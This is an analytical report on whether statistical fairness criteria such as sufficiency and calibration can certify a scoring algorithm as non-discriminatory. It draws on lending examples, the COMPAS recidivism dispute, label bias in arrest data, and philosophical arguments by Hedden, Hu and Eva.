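# Whether statistical fairness criteria such as sufficiency can certify an algorithm as non-discriminatory

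## What the fairness criteria measure and what a certificate would have to show

Statistical fairness criteria test whether a scoring algorithm treats groups of people alike. An auditor uses a record of scores, outcomes and group memberships to calculate a rate for each group, then compares the rates. The choice of rate has been disputed since a 2016 argument over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend.

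A score satisfies sufficiency when people with the same score have the same outcome rate, whatever group they belong to. Lenders, vendors and some philosophers have defended scores by citing sufficiency, or the closely related calibration within groups, as evidence of fairness. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) recommends sufficiency for private insurance, where it means that customers who pay the same premium can expect the same benefits. Whether satisfying sufficiency can certify an algorithm as non-discriminatory depends first on what the criterion measures.

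### A lender and its score

Suppose a lender uses a program to help decide who gets a loan. From each applicant's features (income, debts, payment history), the program computes a score, R, which estimates the chance that the applicant will default. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if the borrower repays. The group, A, is a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and it matters to the audit even if the program has no access to it. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y is 1, here its default rate. Statisticians call the outcome coded 1 "positive" even when it is bad news, so a false positive is someone the lender turned down who would have repaid.

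The program learns from past loans, each of which has a label, the outcome as somebody recorded it, such as "ninety days late within two years". The target is what the lender wants to know, which is whether this person would repay this loan. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) treat the label and the target as the same in lending, because a failure to pay is the event the lender cares about. They worry much more about criminal justice, where the data record arrests but the court wants to know about crimes. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offence, the label departs from the target by different amounts in the two groups. They call such error in the recorded outcome "label bias" and think it is perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Their view of lending is a little generous, because a lender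 sees repayment only from the people it approved and has no label for anyone it refused.

A score is also distinct from a decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) distinguishes the target, the prediction, and the decision made by applying a rule to the prediction, most simply a cut-off.

Suppose the lender once lent to everyone who applied, 100 people from a blue group and 100 from a green group, and waited to see who defaulted.

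| Score | Blue applicants | Blue defaults | Green applicants | Green defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 50 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 18 | 100 | 38 |

The base rates are 18% for blue and 38% for green. The lender plans to refuse anyone who scores 20% or more. Among these applicants, that rule would have turned down 40 blue people and 80 green people.

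### Four criteria, one table

Independence, which many papers call demographic parity, requires the score or the decision to have the same distribution in every group: P(R=r | A=a) = P(R=r). The lender falls far short of this. Half of the green applicants score 60%, compared with a tenth of the blue applicants, and the lender refuses 80% of green applicants and 40% of blue applicants.

Separation, or equalised odds, requires the score to have the same distribution in each group among people who share an outcome: P(R=r | Y=y, A=a) = P(R=r | Y=y). For a yes-or-no decision, this means the groups must have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the rule flags. The rule would have refused 28 of the 82 blue borrowers who repaid (34%) and 44 of the 62 green borrowers who repaid (71%). The false negative rate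 is the share of people with the outcome whom the rule lets through, which is 33% for blue borrowers (6 of 18) and 5% for green borrowers (2 of 38). The score therefore fails separation too, and both differences disadvantage green applicants.

The false positive rate here is the standard one, the share of people without the outcome who are flagged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead describes it as the share of flagged people who turn out not to have the outcome. That share is 70% for blue (28 of 40) and 55% for green (44 of 80), which reverses the order of the groups.

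Sufficiency swaps the roles of score and outcome. Among people with the same score, the outcome rate must be the same in every group: P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) = P(Y=1 | R=r). The score meets this criterion because the default rate in each row is the same for every group: 10% at the lowest score, 20% at the middle score and 60% at the top score.

Calibration within groups also requires the score to equal the probability of the outcome in each group: P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) = r. The score meets this requirement too, since 60% of people with a score of 60% default in both the blue and green groups.

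The two passes and two failures are to be expected, because *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that calibration and a form of separation cannot both hold outside special cases. The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle which to prefer. It favours separation if applicants count as alike when they will behave alike, and sufficiency if they count as alike when they have the same score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about the COMPAS dispute, in which both sides could appeal to the maxim.

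If a score satisfies independence or separation, so do decisions made by applying a single cut-off to it. Benger and Ligett (2026) explain in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that sufficiency is not always preserved in this way, even when the score is each person's true probability. In the table, among the people the lender would refuse, 30% of the blue group default (12 of 40) and 45% of the green group (36 of 80), even though a given score means the same risk in both groups. Benger and Ligett propose a decision rule that takes group membership as an input and may decide some cases by lot.

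Calibrated scores can also lead to decisions with equal error rates, even when base rates differ. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* constructs two groups with base rates of 80% and 20%, gives them calibrated scores, and finds a decision rule with a false positive rate of 20% and no false negatives in both groups. This result depends on the particular numbers, but it shows that calibration of the scores doesn't imply unequal error rates in the decisions, or the reverse, without further facts.

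### What calibration adds to sufficiency

Calibration within groups implies sufficiency, because if the default rate at score r is r in every group, it is the same in every group. Sufficiency does not imply calibration. If the lender replaces scores of 10%, 20% and 60% with 700, 650 and 500, people with the same score still default at the same rate in every group, so sufficiency holds, but the scores are no longer probabilities of default.

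We can fix this by replacing each printed score r with ℓ(r) = P(Y=1 | R=r), the default rate among people with that score. Sufficiency guarantees that this rate is the same for blue and green, so the same replacement works for both groups, and 700 becomes 10% for everyone. If two printed scores have the same default rate, the replacement merges them, and the merged class also has that rate in each group. This is the sense in which Benger and Ligett treat the properties as equivalent up to relabelling.

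Papers still use different names for the same fairness criteria, a problem that Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) called "wildly inconsistent terminology" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Corbett-Davies and Goel use "calibration" for what this report calls sufficiency, while Benger and Ligett list "predictive parity" and "group-calibration" as other names for it.

The difference matters when someone uses the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an extreme case in which the score is 1 − r(x), where r(x) is the true risk of a person with features x. In the table, people with a 10% risk would get a score of 90%, and people with a 60% risk would get 40%. At each score, the default rate is still the same in both groups, so the score satisfies sufficiency. But a lender that read the score as the probability of default would reject its safest customers first.

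Calibration rules that score out, but it allows a score that distinguishes between individuals' risks in one group and not in the other. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives an example that fits the table well. If the blue scores stay the same and every green applicant gets the green average, 38%, then everyone who scores 38% is green, and 38% of them default, so the score is calibrated within groups. But under its cut-off, the lender now refuses all 100 green applicants, including the 20 whose risk is only 10%. The chapter concludes that calibration is a sanity check, and that a model can pass it while being egregiously inaccurate.

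### Three claims about a criterion

People who defend a fairness criterion may be making one of three claims: that any score which fails it is unfair, that any score which passes it is fair, or only that failing it is evidence of unfairness, which calls for a closer look and which a good explanation can rebut. A certificate requires the second claim, but most of the philosophical argument is about the other two.

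The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion with a good claim to be necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different groups. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects even that, arguing that nobody thinks a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring must amount to unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be held to a different standard. Babic and Johnson King, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia also reports, treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as *prima facie* evidence of unfairness. If Hedden is right, a lender whose algorithm is calibrated within groups has met one objection, but every other objection is still open.

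Passing the test may still be some evidence that a score is not discriminatory. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely a discriminatory score would have been to fail. Some discriminatory scores would fail. For example, if the lender added ten percentage points to every green applicant's score, green applicants marked 20% would default 10% of the time, compared with 20% for blue applicants with the same mark, and the test would detect the difference. *Relative notions of fairness* describes this use of calibration, to flag a preference or prejudice that somebody has built into the score.

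A score can come close to satisfying sufficiency even if its developers never considered fairness. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show that, under reasonable conditions, the gap between a score's accuracy and that of the best possible predictor limits how far the score can depart from sufficiency. Training a model for accuracy therefore tends to move its score closer to sufficiency, and further from independence and separation. A lender that reports a calibrated score has mostly shown that it trained its model competently, which is useful to know but doesn't tell an applicant whether the lender discriminated.

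The law divides that suspicion into two wrongs. Disparate treatment is deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is the use of a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. An example is the Duke Power Company's requirement of a high-school diploma for promotion, which the US Supreme Court found in 1971 had little to do with the job. Neither definition includes outcome rates at equal scores. The score that gives every green applicant the green average is calibrated even though it uses group membership directly.

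### What a certificate would have to exclude

Certifying an algorithm means showing that it is non-discriminatory, which takes much more than looking for discrimination and finding none. All four criteria are observational, meaning that an auditor can check them from the joint statistics of features, group, score and outcome alone. A certificate would have to rule out at least five problems that can exist even when an algorithm satisfies the criteria.

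The labels may be wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 30 green defaults at the top score were late payments that staff recorded as defaults for green customers but waived for blue ones. The true default rate at that score is then 40% for green and 60% for blue, and the lender is overcharging or refusing green applicants because of its own staff's bias. The algorithm still passes the audit, because the audit compares scores with the recorded labels, which show a 60% default rate for both groups.

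The score may also leave out information that would have helped lower-risk people in one group, as the green average does. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that someone who has only the scores, outcomes and group memberships, and not the features, can hardly tell whether the score is as accurate as it could be.

People may be missing from the record altogether. In an example from the same chapter, a random half of one group decides not to apply. Halving the green columns in the table gives rows of 1 default in 10, 3 in 15 and 15 in 25, so every rate computed above stays the same. A bank that drove those 50 people away with rude staff or a discouraging website would score the same as before on all four criteria.

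The case where the data are accurate but their causes are unjust is harder to settle. Green borrowers may default more often because employers underpay them or because earlier lenders charged them more. Corbett-Davies and Goel, writing about reoffending, accept that past discrimination produces such differences but think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for reporting them correctly; policymakers can address the differences themselves. *Relative notions of fairness* sets out a rival view, that decision makers have some duty of their own not to perpetuate injustice, though it concedes that this view, taken to its limit, would have banks lend to people who cannot repay. The two sides can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether a lender whose prices reflect the effects of other people's discrimination is itself discriminating. Certifying an algorithm as non-discriminatory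 would require taking a position on that question.

Finally, the lender may use a good score unfairly. Suppose it refuses blue applicants only at a risk of 60%, but green applicants at 20% or more. It then refuses thirty green people at a risk it accepts in thirty blue people. The scores are unchanged and still calibrated within groups, so an auditor would need to see the decisions to detect this.

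## COMPAS, where equal calibration was offered as a defence

Most people who entered the jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 answered a questionnaire for COMPAS, software sold by a company called Northpointe. COMPAS scored each person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2014 Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, warned that such scores might bring bias into the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, but ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, studied the COMPAS scores and reported in May 2016 that they were biased against Black defendants.

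According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores through a public records request, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and kept 7,214 defendants whom they could follow for two years. They counted a new arrest within that time as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

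| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrests among those who scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

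ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. In a regression that controlled for prior crimes, age, sex and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a score above low.

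Northpointe analysed the same data and rejected the finding in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its defence relied on the last row of the table, which shows what statisticians call the positive predictive value, or PPV. A score with the same PPV in every group has "predictive parity". Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS ranked defendants by risk about as well in one race as in the other, which ProPublica had found too. Other critics tested calibration and reported that COMPAS passed. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked both claims on the Broward data. She found that the scores were roughly calibrated by race, in the sense this report calls sufficiency, and had predictive parity at every cut-off from 4 upwards. The error rates differed by race across the whole range of cut-offs.

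This was a good answer to the accusation that COMPAS exaggerated the risk of Black defendants, though only to that one. If it had, Black defendants with a medium or high score would have been rearrested at a lower rate than white defendants with the same label, but their rate was slightly higher. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants were rearrested, compared with 29% of white defendants. A judge who wanted to know how likely a new arrest was had no reason to lower a Black defendant's score.

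### Why the two sides' figures could not both be equal

Chouldechova showed that the error rates and the predictive values are tied together by arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate. The people whom a score correctly flags make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people whom it flags wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

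FPR = p/(1−p) · (1−PPV)/PPV · (1−FNR)

Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 100 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 50 people reoffend and the score flags 30 of them. Since PPV is 0.6, it must flag 50 people in all, including 20 of the 50 who don't reoffend, or 40%. In the second group, the score flags 18 of the 30 people who reoffend and 30 people in all, including 12 of the 70 who don't reoffend, or 17%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

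The Broward figures fit this pattern. If Black defendants had the white base rate but their own PPV and FNR, the formula would give a false positive rate of 27% instead of 45%, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap.

Northpointe could have closed the gap in false positive rates only by giving something else up. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one while keeping PPV equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, up from 28%. She thought it might sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for instance by using a separate cut-off for each race, and she found that even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates.

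She also calculated how the gap would affect sentences if a court punished by score. Suppose a high score means twelve months in jail and a low one means none. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the races is then twelve months times the difference in false positive rates. On the Broward figures, this is about two and a half months, and predictive parity does not reduce it.

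*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* found the same conflict in the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. It considers three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome;
- the same average score in both groups among people who don't.

The theorem is that no score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the features predict every outcome perfectly.

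To see why, let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it, and suppose that both groups have the same y and x. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals that group's base rate p, so p = p·y + (1 − p)·x. This rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the fraction is undefined and the score is right about everyone. The paper also proves that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These results hold however the scores are produced, so they also apply to a judge's private estimates.

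Because the base rates were 51% and 39%, any imperfect calibrated score was bound to have some imbalance, so finding one could not show that Northpointe had built COMPAS badly. The theorem does not determine which condition a court should give up. Philosophers have since argued over that choice, including Hedden, who uses an example about rooms of people holding coins.

### One threshold, unequal errors

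Corbett-Davies and Goel go beyond incompatibility and argue that error rates are a poor measure of fairness in the first place. Their argument starts from the judge's decision. Suppose detaining a defendant costs society c and preventing a crime is worth b. Detaining someone whose risk is r gains r·b on average and costs c, so it is worth doing when r is at least c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the judge should detain everyone whose risk is 50% or more. Provided the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the same threshold applies to everyone, and people at equal risk are treated equally whatever their race.

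A single threshold still usually produces unequal error rates. The lender with blue and green applicants applied one cut-off to accurate risks, yet its false positive rate was about twice as high for the green group. Whether the lender holds both groups to one standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, near the cut-off, but an error rate is an average over everybody, including the many green applicants far above the cut-off. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A group's false positive rate may be higher because the group faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or because more of its members are high-risk, and an auditor can't tell which from the rate alone.

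Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example in which the false positive rate is misleading. Suppose prosecutors begin to charge low-level drug offences that mostly involve Black people, and judges release the new defendants because they pose little risk of violence. The number of detained Black defendants who would not have reoffended stays the same, but the total number of Black defendants who would not reoffend rises, so the Black false positive rate falls. By ProPublica's measure, the system has become fairer to Black people, though the only change is that more of them face charges.

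Forcing the rates to be equal has drawbacks too. Using their own model of violent rearrest in Broward County and an ideal threshold of 25%, Corbett-Davies and Goel find that the best way to equalise false positive rates is to set a threshold of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. Their paper assigns the 17% threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because a lower threshold would raise a false positive rate that is already the higher of the two, and the paper then describes white defendants as facing too strict a standard. Some white defendants would then go to jail at a level of risk at which Black defendants go home, and Black neighbourhoods, where most of the victims of Black defendants live, would bear the extra crime. Discarding information can also equalise the rates. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred Black defendants' scores towards the group average, the rates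 became equal only once the scores were barely better than chance at predicting who would be rearrested.

The argument convinces me that ProPublica's error rates do not prove bias, but it supports Northpointe less than it might seem to. Predictive value is also an infra-marginal average, and it too was unequal under the lender's single threshold. If that inequality does not show bias, then equal predictive values do not show that an algorithm is unbiased. The argument also assumes that r is the defendant's true risk of what society wants to prevent.

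### The same score for women and men

COMPAS did not satisfy sufficiency for every protected characteristic. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that among Broward defendants with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A woman with a seven reoffended about as often as a man with a five, and a gap of about two points persisted across the scale. Rounding risks into ten scores can create small failures of sufficiency, but never a gap of more than one point. ProPublica had found the same pattern in the high-risk category, where 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years.

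The failed test reflected a real fault in the scores, because a judge who applied one cut-off to them would detain women who posed less risk than men he released. The fault arose because the calculation left out sex, and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. Northpointe sold a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it. Wisconsin does use sex-specific scores. Its Supreme Court approved the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016) on the ground that it makes the scores more accurate, but did not rule on whether it violates equal protection.

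Fixing the failure of sufficiency therefore meant using a protected characteristic to score people, which a ban on disparate treatment is supposed to prevent. COMPAS was calibrated by race, but a female defendant could not have learned from that whether her own score was too high.

### What the scores predicted was arrest

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about much else, but both measured reoffending by arrests, which misses people who reoffend without being caught. Chouldechova raised this problem at the end of her paper. According to the FBI figures she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably had. If the chance of being caught differs by group, she wrote, the results of fairness tests may be misleading.

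To see how badly, take two groups, East and West. In each, some members have a 20% chance of offending and the rest have a 40% chance. Offences lead to an arrest 80% of the time in East and 40% of the time in West. Suppose that nobody offends more than once and that police arrest only people who have offended. A program with plenty of data learns to predict arrests perfectly well, and gives these scores:

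| Chance of offending | Score in East | Score in West |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 8% |
| 40% | 32% | 16% |

Among people who score 16%, 16% of those in each group have a new arrest, so both sufficiency and calibration within groups hold. But those from West have a 40% chance of offending, twice the 20% chance for those from East.

A judge who detains everyone scored at 16% or above will jail all of East and only the riskier part of West. People with a 20% chance of offending will be jailed if they come from East but released if they come from West. The judge has applied a single threshold to a calibrated score, in line with the infra-marginality argument, but has still treated equally risky people differently because of where the police look.

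The audit can also reject an accurate score. Suppose a score gave each person's true chance of offending, either 20% or 40%. Among people who scored 20%, 16% of those from East would have a new arrest, compared with 8% of those from West. The score would fail sufficiency, and an auditor with only arrest records would reject it in favour of the score that jails all of East. More arrest records would not help, because they would contain the same error. The same problem can arise wherever the label is a proxy for something else, as it did with a US health-care score that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness.

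Developers can make this worse by trying to predict arrests more accurately. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, ask whether a model that predicts arrests should use a defendant's neighbourhood. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives where police patrol heavily, that person has probably offended less in the past, because it takes fewer offences to build up a given record there. They will probably also offend less in future, if neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, but they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

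They prove more generally that a feature should be left out if, with the other features held fixed, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the target in the other. They then tested this on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, comparing a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The arrests were real, but the future offences were simulated because nobody has a record of those. The exercise shows what follows from different assumptions about crime and neighbourhood, but not which assumption is true of the county. Still, it limits the result of Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt that training for accuracy brings a score closer to sufficiency. If the labels are arrests, training for accuracy brings the score closer to sufficiency for arrests, which may take it further from sufficiency for crime.

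How much this matters for COMPAS depends on how much arrest rates really differ between groups. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) varied the assumed error in arrest records for each group. They found, on two real criminal justice data sets, that even small biases could cast doubt on the conclusions of a fairness analysis.

Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that, as most critics expect, Black and Hispanic people who commit drug crimes are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who do. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, since the racial make-up of people arrested for it roughly matches victims' reports of who committed it.

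Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that suggestion on police records of about 3.5 million violent offences, each with one offender and one victim, from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. They found a racial gap in the opposite direction. 56% of the offences by white people led to an arrest, compared with 42% of those by Black people. The gap was widest for robbery (36% and 19%) and aggravated assault (62% and 44%), and small for murder and rape.

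Most of the 14-point gap came from where the offences happened. In Memphis, where 89% of the people reported for simple assault were Black, 26% of those assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57% were Black, 54% of the assaults did. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people in heavily policed Black neighbourhoods may be less willing to help the police, but they can't tell from their data which is right. When they tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race by regression, even whether the effect was positive or negative depended on which crimes they included, so the 14-point gap doesn't measure how differently police treat Black and white suspects who are otherwise identical.

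Nashville and Memphis closely resemble the invented example of East and West, because Nashville police make arrests at about twice the rate of Memphis police. A score that accurately predicted arrests for assault in both cities would give the same number to a Nashville defendant and to a Memphis defendant who was about twice as likely to commit an assault.

The label may well understate the risk that Black defendants will commit violent crimes, and it probably overstates the risk that they will commit drug crimes. The main COMPAS score was meant to predict any new misdemeanour or felony, so it combines both kinds of crime. I don't think the Broward data can show which error is larger, so the equal arrest rates that Northpointe offered in its defence are compatible with a score that was too harsh on Black defendants, too lenient, or about right.

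To settle it, an auditor would need to know how often an offence leads to an arrest in each group. Police records can't show this because they leave out crimes nobody reported, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. Fogliato and colleagues point to victim surveys and to studies that ask people about their own offending as better sources. But the self-report studies have mostly followed young people in a few places, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to adults in a Florida jail.

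## Hedden's rooms of coins, and whether fairness requires calibration

ProPublica and Northpointe wanted kinds of equality that were incompatible because Black and white defendants in Broward County had different base rates. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden showed that a fair score can fail statistical criteria even when the groups' base rates are equal. In his example, a perfectly fair predictor fails ten of the eleven criteria he considers.

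### Two rooms of twenty people

In Hedden's example, everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes at random to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

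Room A contains twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Then nine of the twelve and one of the eight get heads in room A, and six of the first ten and four of the second ten get heads in room B. The base rate is 50% in both rooms.

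| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
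| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predictions of heads per actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row corresponds to a criterion that requires the two rooms to match, and the rooms differ in every row. The predictor satisfies only calibration within groups, which means that in either room, a fraction x of the people with a score of x get heads.

But the predictor doesn't wrong anyone for being in room B. It ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact about each person, which has nothing to do with their room, and no other method can be expected to predict better. Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. The rates differ because the coins in room B are mostly close to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict than those in room A. This is the problem of infra-marginality again, though here the two rooms have the same base rate.

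One might object that a prediction about a coin cannot be unfair to anyone because nothing depends on it. Hedden replies that attaching prizes and penalties to the predictions would not create any unfairness between the rooms. He concedes that real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar spreads of risk than his rooms do. But a single fair predictor that fails a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require that criterion.

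Hedden is much more cautious about calibration. His coin example gives no argument for it, since calibration is only the one criterion the example does not rule out. His separate argument, that the same score should be equally good evidence about everyone, may support only the weaker property of sufficiency. He also says that calibration is "likely not sufficient" for fairness, so a lender cannot cite him as saying that a calibrated score is fair. He thinks fairness may also require a predictor to ignore group membership and proxies for it.

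Hedden's rooms show how little passing the criteria proves. Suppose a predictor ignores the coins, gives all forty people a score of 0.5 and predicts heads for everyone. It is calibrated in both rooms, and every rate in the table that can be calculated is equal between them, so it does better on the criteria than Hedden's predictor.

Calibration can also conflict with a ban on using group membership. In a variation Hedden describes, the coins have no labels, but we know that everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. The only way to calibrate the scores is to use the room each person is in. Hedden says that if he had to give up one of the two requirements, he would give up the ban on using group membership.

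### People are not coins

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) bases its reply to Hedden on the fact that a court cannot release a defendant a thousand times to see how often he reoffends, as we can toss a coin a thousand times to learn its bias. To estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years, researchers follow a thousand 50-year-olds and assign each of them the share who die of it. Nearly all machine learning about people estimates individual chances from groups in this way. Each of Hedden's coins, by contrast, has its own chance of landing heads, which doesn't depend on anyone else's coin.

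Viganò and colleagues think the difference matters morally because people have some claim to be treated as individuals, and a prediction drawn from other people's behaviour goes against that claim. One of them, Hertweck, adds in a later summary, also called *People are not coins* (2023), that other duties can override this claim, for instance when a prediction prevents a greater harm. The prediction must still be fair in such cases, and fairness might require equal error rates. Hedden's example would not show otherwise, because it concerns a different kind of prediction.

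Hedden's paper contains a good answer. He replaces the coins with people about whom an algorithm makes any calibrated prediction, such as whether they will default on a loan, and assigns them to the two rooms at random. Even if the algorithm learned only from data on other borrowers, it can fail all ten criteria, depending on who ends up in which room, without anyone suffering because of their room. So the argument doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from.

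This answer doesn't address the difference between race and rooms that are assigned at random. Someone could hold that equal error rates matter only between groups with a history of mistreatment, and no example about rooms would refute that. But they would need a separate argument to show which rates must be equal and why.

The difference between people and coins is a bigger problem for calibration itself. The number on a coin is a fact about that coin, but a lender's score of 20% for an applicant is a fact about past borrowers who resembled her, and she resembles different borrowers in different ways.

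### What a score of eight means for Emily

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses this to object to the main argument for calibration, which is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Everyone belongs to many groups. The table below gives Hu's example. Everyone in it has a risk score of 8, the eight cells contain equal numbers of people, and each figure is the share of people in that cell who have the outcome.

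| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score passes the test by race, since 80% of Black people and 80% of white people with an 8 have the outcome. It also passes by age, and by race and age combined. It fails by sex, since 92.5% of men with an 8 have the outcome, compared with 67.5% of women.

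Emily is white, 20 and female. Her score of 8 means 80% if we think of her as white, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Choosing between such figures is called the reference class problem, and it has troubled statisticians since the nineteenth century. Calibration by race would settle what Emily's score means only if race were the right class for her, so that nothing else we learned about her would change the estimate. Scores would mean the same for everyone only if race were the right class for everyone.

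Multicalibration, which calibrates a score within many more groups at once, helps but cannot fully solve the problem. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor we can form a group from the people it got wrong.

A defender of calibration might make the weaker claim that scores mean the same on average for white people as a group and Black people as a group. Hu says this is little comfort to the person affected by the score. Hedden's version of this defense is that calibration protects people against unfairness due to their group membership. Hu replies that outcome statistics can't show that a score is wrong because the person is Black, rather than because they are 35, or male, or all three.

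The best answer to Hu is that the objection weakens the evidence from passing a calibration test more than the evidence from failing one. Hu accepts that if scores are miscalibrated for some grouping, at least two people with the same score have different chances of the outcome. Calibration can therefore still be used as a diagnostic, even on Hu's argument. For example, the COMPAS scores turned out to overstate women's risk relative to men's, which was worth knowing and possible to correct even though nobody had worked out the one true risk of each woman. But Emily can infer almost nothing about whether her own score is right from the fact that the scores are calibrated by race.

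### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva also thinks that requiring calibration within every group is too demanding. He would consider only groups that matter for social or historical reasons, and in 2022 he proposed a different test for them, called base rate tracking. A score passes if the difference between any two of these groups' average scores equals the difference between their base rates, in both size and direction.

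Eva's example against calibration, which Hu reproduces, is an algorithm that scores drivers by credit history alone. The example has four kinds of driver, in equal numbers.

| | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young and old drivers both have an average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%, so the algorithm tracks base rates. It fails sufficiency, because the old are safer than the young among drivers who score 5% and more dangerous among those who score 10%. Eva argues that the two errors cancel out, so the algorithm favours neither age group. Hu objects that an old driver with good credit gains nothing from the leniency shown to old drivers with bad credit, and that the algorithm divides young drivers by a feature that makes no difference to their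 risk.

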